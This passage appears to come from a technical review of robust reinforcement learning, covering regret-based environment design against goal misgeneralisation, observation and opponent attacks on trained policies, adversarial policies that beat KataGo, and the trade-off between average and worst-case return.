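Domain randomisation trains only once on each level that separates the goals, whereas ACCEL can store such a level, replay it and make edited copies. The edits in the main experiments changed things like the walls and the starting position but never moved the cheese, so the copies normally separated the goals too. A few rare levels could therefore supply a large part of the training.

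Robust PLR can repeat levels but not edit them, and it was the least robust of the regret-based methods when it also had to estimate regret. Even so, every regret-based method learned the intended goal in the corner world at a share of 1%, while domain randomisation needed 10%. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried 122 cheese positions in one maze, some of the policies failed at particular positions.

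Longer training helped domain randomisation only a little. In the dish world, it gradually stopped misgeneralising at a share of 0.1%. At lower shares, it was still less robust after 1.5 billion steps than most of the regret-based methods were after 200 million.

The dish world was also built to encourage the proxy. The policy's input had six layers showing the dish's position and only one showing the cheese. When the dish also had just one layer, all the methods were fairly robust, even at low shares. The adversary offered about as many separating levels in both cases, so the extra layers seem to have affected what the policy learned from the levels rather than which levels it received.

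An adversary that minimises return didn't help. Under most training distributions in the corner world, about 80% of the mazes it stored were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of ordinary random mazes. The resulting policies did badly even with the cheese in the corner.

### Why estimated regret failed with keys and chests

When ACCEL had to estimate regret, it did worse than domain randomisation in the keys and chests environment. It used the highest return the learner had achieved on a level in place of the best possible return. This estimate is too low until the learner has played the level well, and a policy that gathers keys first is unlikely to play a level with only three chests well by chance.

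The following figures illustrate the problem, with each chest worth 1 and no discounting. The policy often runs out of time while collecting keys.

| Level | Best possible | Best so far | Current average | True regret | Estimated regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 keys, 10 chests | 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 keys, 3 chests | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The adversary would keep the first level and discard the second, even though the second has four times the regret. Domain randomisation at least samples separating levels at their original rate. ACCEL can fill its memory with edited copies of the wrong levels, which probably explains why it did even worse than robust PLR here.

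Exact regret solved the problem, but computing it required comparing 21,600 possible orders of collecting keys and chests for each level. With ten keys and ten chests, there would be about $2 \times 10^{17}$ orders to compare, so designers of larger environments will usually have to rely on estimates.

### Can the adversary reach the levels that matter?

The theorem covers deployment only if the level space contains the situations that arise in deployment. If the cheese is in the corner in every available level, going to the corner has zero regret. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses the term "goal-environment ambiguity" for two goals that lead to the same behaviour in training but not elsewhere. Selecting among the training levels cannot resolve this ambiguity.

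A wider level space can teach the intended goal. In a further experiment, Abdel Sadek and colleagues let ACCEL's edits move the cheese. The agent trained with ACCEL learned the intended goal even when the generator always put the cheese in the corner. The designer had to make the cheese's position adjustable, but didn't have to know that the corner was the proxy.

It can be harder to see which features of the environment an adversary should be able to adjust. Shah and colleagues built a grid world in which an agent collects apples while monsters chase it, and shields protect it from them. They trained one agent in 25-step episodes, where monsters were almost always around, so collecting shields was nearly always a good idea. In 200-step episodes, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields it no longer needed. An adversary that could only rearrange the monsters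 in 25-step episodes might never produce this situation. Training in 100-step episodes fixed the problem.

There is some evidence that regret-based training can help slightly on levels outside its level space. In one experiment, the generator placed the cheese only within a small square around the corner, but in testing the cheese could be anywhere. Domain randomisation did badly for every size of square, while the regret-based methods sometimes learned to go to the cheese. The theorem doesn't predict this, so a designer can't rely on it.

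If no separating levels are available, the agent could ask for help when it is in doubt. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Danesh and colleagues, 2024) found that this consistently improved results in CoinRun. But when the agent used its internal state to decide when to ask, it asked only after it had made mistakes. The internal state did not seem to represent the coin at all, in which case a coin in an unusual place would give the agent no reason to ask.

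### Is the reward right in rare levels?

The regret-based methods also need a reward that is correct in the separating levels. This is easy in a grid world, where a program knows the position of the cheese. Elsewhere, the designer may not have decided what the right behaviour is. For example, Langosco and colleagues trained a policy to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, and it chose the gem 89% of the time. Whether this is a mistake depends on whether the designer cared about the colour or the shape, and the training reward was consistent with both.

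A reward model trained on examples may also be wrong in unusual cases. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, showed that a reward model can have low error on its data and still produce a policy with large regret. They attribute this mainly to the change in distribution when a policy optimises the learned reward.

A regret-seeking adversary could make such errors worse, because offering rare levels more often is useful only if the reward in those levels is right. Suppose a camera mistakes a yellow block for cheese in one maze in a thousand. In that maze, going to the block earns a measured reward of 1, and going to the real cheese earns 0. A policy that correctly goes to the cheese therefore has a measured regret of 1, so the adversary keeps offering the maze until the policy learns to go to the block. Domain randomisation would offer the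 maze only once in a thousand episodes.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge this assumption and suggest treating the true goal as uncertain in rare levels. That would require a different objective, since ordinary regret depends on a known reward.

### Better adversaries and persistent goals

Abdel Sadek and colleagues hope that regret-based training will improve as AI systems become more capable, because a more capable adversary should be better at finding or building rare levels with high regret. But the keys-and-chests result suggests that an adversary that is good at producing levels can make matters worse if its measure of regret is poor. Rutherford and colleagues found that the usual measures are poor, as did *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*.

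The newer scores might not help teach the intended goal either. Learnability and maximised negative advantage are both zero on levels the policy never solves, which would rule out a maze where the mouse always runs past the cheese. Before either score could favour that maze, the mouse would have to reach the cheese by accident, perhaps because it lay on the way to the corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that nobody had studied learnability as a remedy for goal misgeneralisation.

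The order of training may also matter. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in small mazes. Most agents trained on one object and then on another. The researchers then placed two objects in each maze and recorded which one the agent reached first. The preferences were consistent enough that a single score for each object predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the pairs held back for testing.

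Agents often kept goals from the first stage after the second, even when the second object shared no features with the first. If the two objects shared a feature, such as colour, the agents learned to value that feature more and the new feature less. Swapping the order of the stages could significantly change the final preferences.

This could be a problem for regret-based training, because a policy may learn the proxy from ordinary levels long before the adversary finds a level where the proxy and the intended goal conflict. However, a regret-seeking adversary would penalise agents for pursuing the old goal, and the second stage of training never did this to these 108 agents. Brown and Young didn't train against such an adversary, and there seems to be no published test of regret-based training against goal misgeneralisation in environments larger than the 13-by-13 grids.

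## Does a policy trained this way withstand other attacks?

Training against an adversary prepares a policy for the changes that this adversary can make, but a real attacker may be able to make others. Opponents differ in what they control, and training against each kind gives a different guarantee if it reaches an equilibrium:

| What the opponent changes | Example | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | Friction, pushes | A minimum return under all physics in the uncertainty set |
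| Actions | A motor that distorts commands | A minimum return under every distortion within a limit |
| Observations | A sensor that reports a false position | A minimum return under every false reading within a limit |
| Another player's moves | An opponent at a board game | At least the value of the game against any opponent, if the game is zero-sum |
| The level | Walls and goal | A maximum regret on every level in the level space |

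How often the opponent can act also matters. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that opponents limited to a few physical parameters often produce more plausible changes than those that interfere at every step.

The guarantee can also concern safety instead of return. In *Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Disturbances*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2023) look for the **robust invariant set**, which contains every state from which some policy can stay safe forever despite the worst disturbances. Suppose a car driving towards a wall at 10 metres per second can brake at 5 metres per second squared. It needs 10 metres to stop, or 12.5 if an opponent can weaken the braking to 4. A car 11 metres from the wall is therefore normally safe but outside the robust set. In experiments on classic control tasks, the paper's policies never broke the safety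 limits under disturbances from a trained opponent, while policies from other methods often did. But the guarantee doesn't cover false distance readings, which could still cause a crash.

A variant of the two-armed maze shows how protection against one kind of attack can fail against another. The goal is now worth 1 in either arm, and a lamp at the fork shows which one. A slow route along a ledge also reaches the goal, whichever arm it is in. One opponent can push the agent, which delays it in a corridor but knocks it off the ledge. Another can make the lamp show the wrong arm.

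| Policy | No attack | Pushes | False lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the lamp | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Take the ledge | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Toss a coin | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.5 |

Training against pushes selects the first policy, which fails completely against a false lamp, while training against false lamps selects the second, which fails at the first push. A designer who fears both attacks should choose the coin toss, although it is the worst policy when there is no attack.

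### When the opponent changes only the observations

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, introduced the **state-adversarial Markov decision process**. In state $s$, the adversary shows the policy a state $\hat{s}$ from an allowed set $B(s)$, such as all positions within a GPS receiver's margin of error. The policy acts on $\hat{s}$, but the environment continues from the true state. A fixed policy's worst-case value is then

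$$V(s) = \min_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat{s}) \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[r(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big]$$

Unlike in a robust Markov decision process, $T$ is fixed, so the opponent can do harm only by misleading the policy.

An ordinary Markov decision process always has a policy that is best in every state at once. Zhang and colleagues proved that such a policy may not exist when an adversary controls the observations and the policy has no memory. In the maze without its ledge, for example, always going left earns 1 when the goal is on the left, and always going right earns 1 when it is on the right, but no policy earns 1 in both cases if the adversary can switch the lamp. The designer has to decide how much each state matters, and the best compromise may involve choosing actions at random.

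They also proved a limit on the damage. It depends on how much the policy's action probabilities can change when the adversary alters the observation, measured by the total variation distance $D$. (If the probability of going left falls from 0.6 to 0.5 and the probability of going right rises to match, $D$ is 0.1.) The loss is at most

$$2\left[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right] r_{\max}\, D_{\max}$$

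where $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible size of a reward. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the factor in front of $D_{\max}$ is about 19,800 times $r_{\max}$. Returns can't differ by more than 200 times $r_{\max}$, so the bound is informative only if no allowed change to an observation shifts the action probabilities by more than about 1%. Still, it suggests a practical method, which is to add a penalty during training for responding differently to similar observations.

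### Trained attackers

Early attacks on observations followed fixed rules. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021), the attacker is a reinforcement learner. If the policy is fixed, choosing false observations is an ordinary decision problem, in which the attacker's action is the observation it shows the policy and its reward is the negative of the policy's reward. The attacker needs to run the policy but doesn't need to see its weights.

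One demonstration used a small grid with traps and no neural network. The policy was optimal when it saw its true position, but an attacker that could shift the reported position by one square made it walk into a trap repeatedly. A controller with eight memory states almost completely defeated the same attacker, because a sequence of false positions can reveal more than a single one.

Zhang and colleagues then alternated between training policies and training attackers. The table gives average returns for two simulated robots without an attack and under the most damaging of six attacks. For each method, they trained 21 policies and reported the one with median robustness.

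| Training | Cheetah, no attack | Cheetah, attacked | Ant, no attack | Ant, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7117 | −660 | 5687 | −872 |
| Penalty only | 3632 | 3028 | 4292 | 2511 |
| Trained attacker | 5417 | 2170 | 4894 | 33 |
| Trained attacker, memory and penalty | 6157 | 4806 | 5359 | 3765 |

The negative returns mean the attacker made the robots run backwards. On the ant, which has many more sensor readings, training against an attacker gave little protection without the penalty. The penalty makes the network less sensitive to small changes, while the attacker exposes bad decisions that even a perfect network could make.

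*Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021) introduced a later attack, PA-AD, which learns which way to push the policy's behaviour and then finds a false observation that pushes it that way. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2025) tested older defences against it. On the simulated walker, a policy trained with the penalty earned 4875 without an attack, 3356 under the 2021 trained attacker and 997 under PA-AD. But PA-AD was the weaker of the two attacks against an undefended hopper, so a defence that survives one strong attack may still fail against another.

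Most of these attacks can change each sensor reading or pixel by at most a small amount, $\epsilon$. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that defences based on diffusion models, which are used to generate and clean up images, can cope with such attacks even when $\epsilon$ is large. It therefore proposes attacks that ignore this limit. For example, erasing the ball from a video game changes only a few pixels, but by a large amount.

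Newer defences still have this gap. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) assumes that the learner knows $\epsilon$, or an upper limit on it, and can use the true state during training. Its threat model excludes the diffusion attacks. *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (2026) gives the first algorithm for finding approximate equilibria when the players can use past observations.

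### Perturbations linked over time

An attacker with only a limit on size can report a position too far left at one step and too far right at the next. Real errors usually last longer, as when a steady wind pushes a drone or a sensor drifts. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust Reinforcement Learning Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, add a second limit, $\bar\epsilon$, on how much the perturbation $p_t$ can change between steps:

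$$\lVert p_t \rVert \le \epsilon, \qquad \lVert p_{t+1} - p_t \rVert \le \bar\epsilon$$

They usually set $\bar\epsilon$ to a fifth of $\epsilon$, so an error needs ten steps to move from one limit to the opposite one.

The second limit removes options, so a perfect attacker could not do more harm under it. But the linked attacks did more harm to an existing defence than the earlier attacks had, and they became less effective when the limit was loosened. Liang and colleagues suggest that a smaller range of choices makes a good attack easier to find, and that steady pressure in one direction is hard to resist. Because the earlier rules also allowed the linked attacks, the earlier attackers had not found the worst case.

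Their defence, GRAD, uses policy-space response oracles, the method that builds up a list of strategies for each player. Under linked attacks on observations, its average return was 45% higher than that of the best competing method. The comparison included a method that had also trained against linked attacks, so practice with them doesn't fully explain the advantage. GRAD also did better against attacks on actions and against simultaneous attacks on observations and actions. Its main drawback is the amount of computation it requires, because each new strategy needs its own training run.

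*TCRL* (2026) extends linked attacks to policies that must also keep a safety cost below a limit. The change it allows from one perturbation to the next grows at every step by a fraction of the previous perturbation's size, so the perturbations can become less closely linked as an episode goes on.

### Opponents that win by behaving strangely

An attacker usually can't edit what a policy sees, but it may be able to act in the same environment. In *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019), the targets were policies controlling simulated humanoid robots that play sumo, take penalty kicks or try to run past a blocker. These policies had learned by self-play, training against copies or earlier versions of the players in the same training run. Gleave and colleagues froze each policy and trained a new opponent against it for less than 3% as many time steps as the original training.

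In the running game, a normal blocker won 47% of the time. The new one won 86% of the time without ever standing up. It fell to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner usually fell over without being touched. When the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of games against this opponent. Hiding a normal blocker's position made the runner worse, so seeing the blocker usually helped the runner but also made it vulnerable to this attack.

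A blocker that moved at random or lay still won less than 1% of the time, so unfamiliar behaviour alone wasn't enough to win. The attack was less reliable in sumo, where an opponent that falls over loses. The trained opponent knelt in the middle of the ring and won 88% of games against one wrestler, but only 62% and 45% against two others.

Training the runner further against the new blocker reduced the blocker's success rate from 87% to about 10%. Gleave and colleagues then repeated the attack on the retrained runner, and the next blocker won at least as often as the first had. But it had to trip the runner physically, which suggests that the retraining had stopped the original trick from working.

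### Superhuman Go programs

These robots were not especially skilled, so better training might have removed their weaknesses. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* using KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. KataGo learned by self-play and chooses moves by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations.

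Their first attacker got KataGo to end the game too early. This attacker won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, but a simple rule about passing stopped it. The next attacker got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo often rated its chances of winning above 99% until just before the capture. This second attacker won 97% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which is enough to play far better than any human. When KataGo examined ten million positions per move, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games.

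The attacker lost to amateur Go players. A human expert learned its strategy from its games and, without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online.

In December 2022, KataGo's developer changed its training so that a small share of games began from positions with such rings. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of KataGo and two defences of their own. For one, they trained KataGo and an attacker against each other for nine rounds. For the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board in local patches, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The table combines their results with those of Wang and colleagues, who tested the first two programs.

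| Program | Defence | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | None | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Practice with ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | More of the same practice | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Practice with newer attacks too | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine-round program | Repeated training against attackers | 65,536 | 42% |
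| Transformer program | Different network | 65,536 | 78% |

Each program faced an attacker trained or adapted to beat it, so the rows don't measure the defences on a common scale. The defences worked against attacks already seen. The May 2023 program, for example, won all 50 test games against the original attacker with modest search. The defences also increased the compute needed for new attacks. One attacker trained separately against the nine-round program won 81% of games at 512 positions per move but 4% at 4,096.

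Almost all the successful attacks still used a ring. The variations look minor to people, who can defend against all of them in a similar way, but each defended program had apparently learned to recognise only particular kinds of ring. One new attack got KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, and won 91% of games against the December 2023 program at 512 positions per move. There seem to be no published results since 2024 of a Go program that withstands a freshly trained attacker.

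### What this shows about self-play

Self-play already trains a policy against a learned opponent, and idealised versions of it provably reach a Nash equilibrium. If two Go players take each colour equally often, an equilibrium player wins at least half its games on average, whatever the opponent does. KataGo lost 97% of games to one opponent, so its training had stopped far from equilibrium. The strongest possible opponent may win even more often, since a trained attacker gives only a lower bound on how badly a policy can lose.

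Self-play can miss such weaknesses because both players share them. KataGo rarely faced an opponent that built rings deliberately, just as the board-game defenders rarely faced lopsided splits. The results also form a cycle, as in rock, paper, scissors. The attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the attacker. Improving against similar opponents therefore doesn't guarantee improving against all opponents.

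A separate attacker can instead be too weak. *Keep on Going* (2025), a paper on humanoid robots, notes that an attacker in a zero-sum game may not keep improving, and the policy can then overfit to it. To address this, the paper rewards the attacker specifically for causing safety failures.

Tseng and colleagues suggest training against many more kinds of attack, or using methods such as policy-space response oracles. The computation required is an obstacle, because training the attackers in their nine-round experiment took 18 times as much as training the defender.

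### Does adversarial training help with natural changes?

Some evidence suggests that training a policy to resist deliberate attacks can make it worse at handling ordinary changes. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, compared adversarial changes to observations with natural ones. *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) summarises the result by saying that certified adversarial training limits generalisation. Certified methods calculate limits on how far a small change to the input can alter the network's output. *Detecting Adversarial Directions in Deep Reinforcement Learning to Make Robust Decisions* (2023) adds that adversarially trained policies generalise substantially worse than ordinary ones, and that attackers can still fool them without access to their weights.

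These findings come mainly from one line of research on policies trained against small changes to observations. A network trained to ignore small differences may also ignore some that matter. Robust adversarial reinforcement learning, in which the training opponent applies forces instead of changing observations, improved results under altered mass and friction, although later comparisons were mixed.

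Other results favour adversarial training. Zhang and colleagues reported in 2020 that their penalty noticeably improved performance in several environments even without an attack. Liang and colleagues trained GRAD against deliberate changes to actions, then replaced up to 20% of its actions with random ones. GRAD did better than methods designed for disturbed actions, although it had never trained with such noise. *A Dual-Agent Adversarial Framework for Robust Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses attacks specifically to improve generalisation, by having two learners disrupt the part of each other's network that interprets observations.

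Adversarial training therefore seems to help when the opponent's changes resemble those the policy will meet later. It may do harm when they don't.

### Varying levels and opponents together

A policy in a competitive game can fail because of the level, the opponent or a particular combination of the two. *MAESTRO* (2023) extends unsupervised environment design to such games. The example below gives a learner's regret for two levels and two opponents:

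| | Opponent 1 | Opponent 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level A | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Level B | 0 | 0.7 | 0.35 |
| Average | 0.2 | 0.55 | |

A designer who chooses the level and the opponent separately, by average regret, gets level A with opponent 2. The learner's regret is 0.4 there, but 0.7 on level B with the same opponent.

Samvelyan's 2025 thesis, *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, describes MAESTRO, which keeps a population of opponents and a separate memory of levels for each. It tests the learner on newly generated levels and stores the combinations of level and opponent with high regret for replay. The method outperformed strong alternatives in several two-player games. At a Nash equilibrium, the learner has a minimax regret policy over levels and opponents together, but the Go results are a reason for caution about this guarantee, because self-play had not reached an equilibrium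 there.

### The trade-off between average and worst-case return

Li and colleagues measured how much performance a policy loses when it is trained to withstand false observations. They compared ordinary training, training against an adversary that minimises return, and their own method, BARPO. BARPO combines some ordinary training with training against an adversary that looks for the false observation that changes the policy's behaviour most, which is a less extreme aim than minimising return. The table gives average returns, where "attacked" means under the worst of six attacks.

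| Training | Hopper | Walker | Cheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no attack | 3081 | 4662 | 5048 | 5381 |
| Worst-case adversary, no attack | 2101 | 2095 | 1412 | 1709 |
| BARPO, no attack | 3684 | 4732 | 4837 | 5024 |
| Ordinary, attacked | 79 | 336 | −213 | −3107 |
| Worst-case adversary, attacked | 1001 | 1270 | 1079 | 1648 |
| BARPO, attacked | 1340 | 2699 | 3181 | 2825 |

Training against the worst-case adversary reduced returns by 32% to 72% when there was no attack. Some trade-offs are unavoidable. In the maze with the lamp, no policy can both follow a truthful lamp and ignore a false one. But if false observations never change which action is best, the ordinary optimal policy is also optimal under attack. Li and colleagues therefore attribute the loss in such tasks to the training process. With a very strong adversary, there are many poor policies that small changes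 can't improve, and training gets stuck at one of them. This happened from about a third of the starting policies even in a problem with two states and two actions.

By these figures, training against the worst-case adversary gives a higher average return than ordinary training only if the worst attack occurs in more than about 44% of episodes for the ant, 52% for the hopper, and 73% or 74% for the cheetah and the walker. For BARPO, the threshold is about 6% for the cheetah and the ant. On the hopper and the walker, BARPO has a higher return than ordinary training even without attacks.
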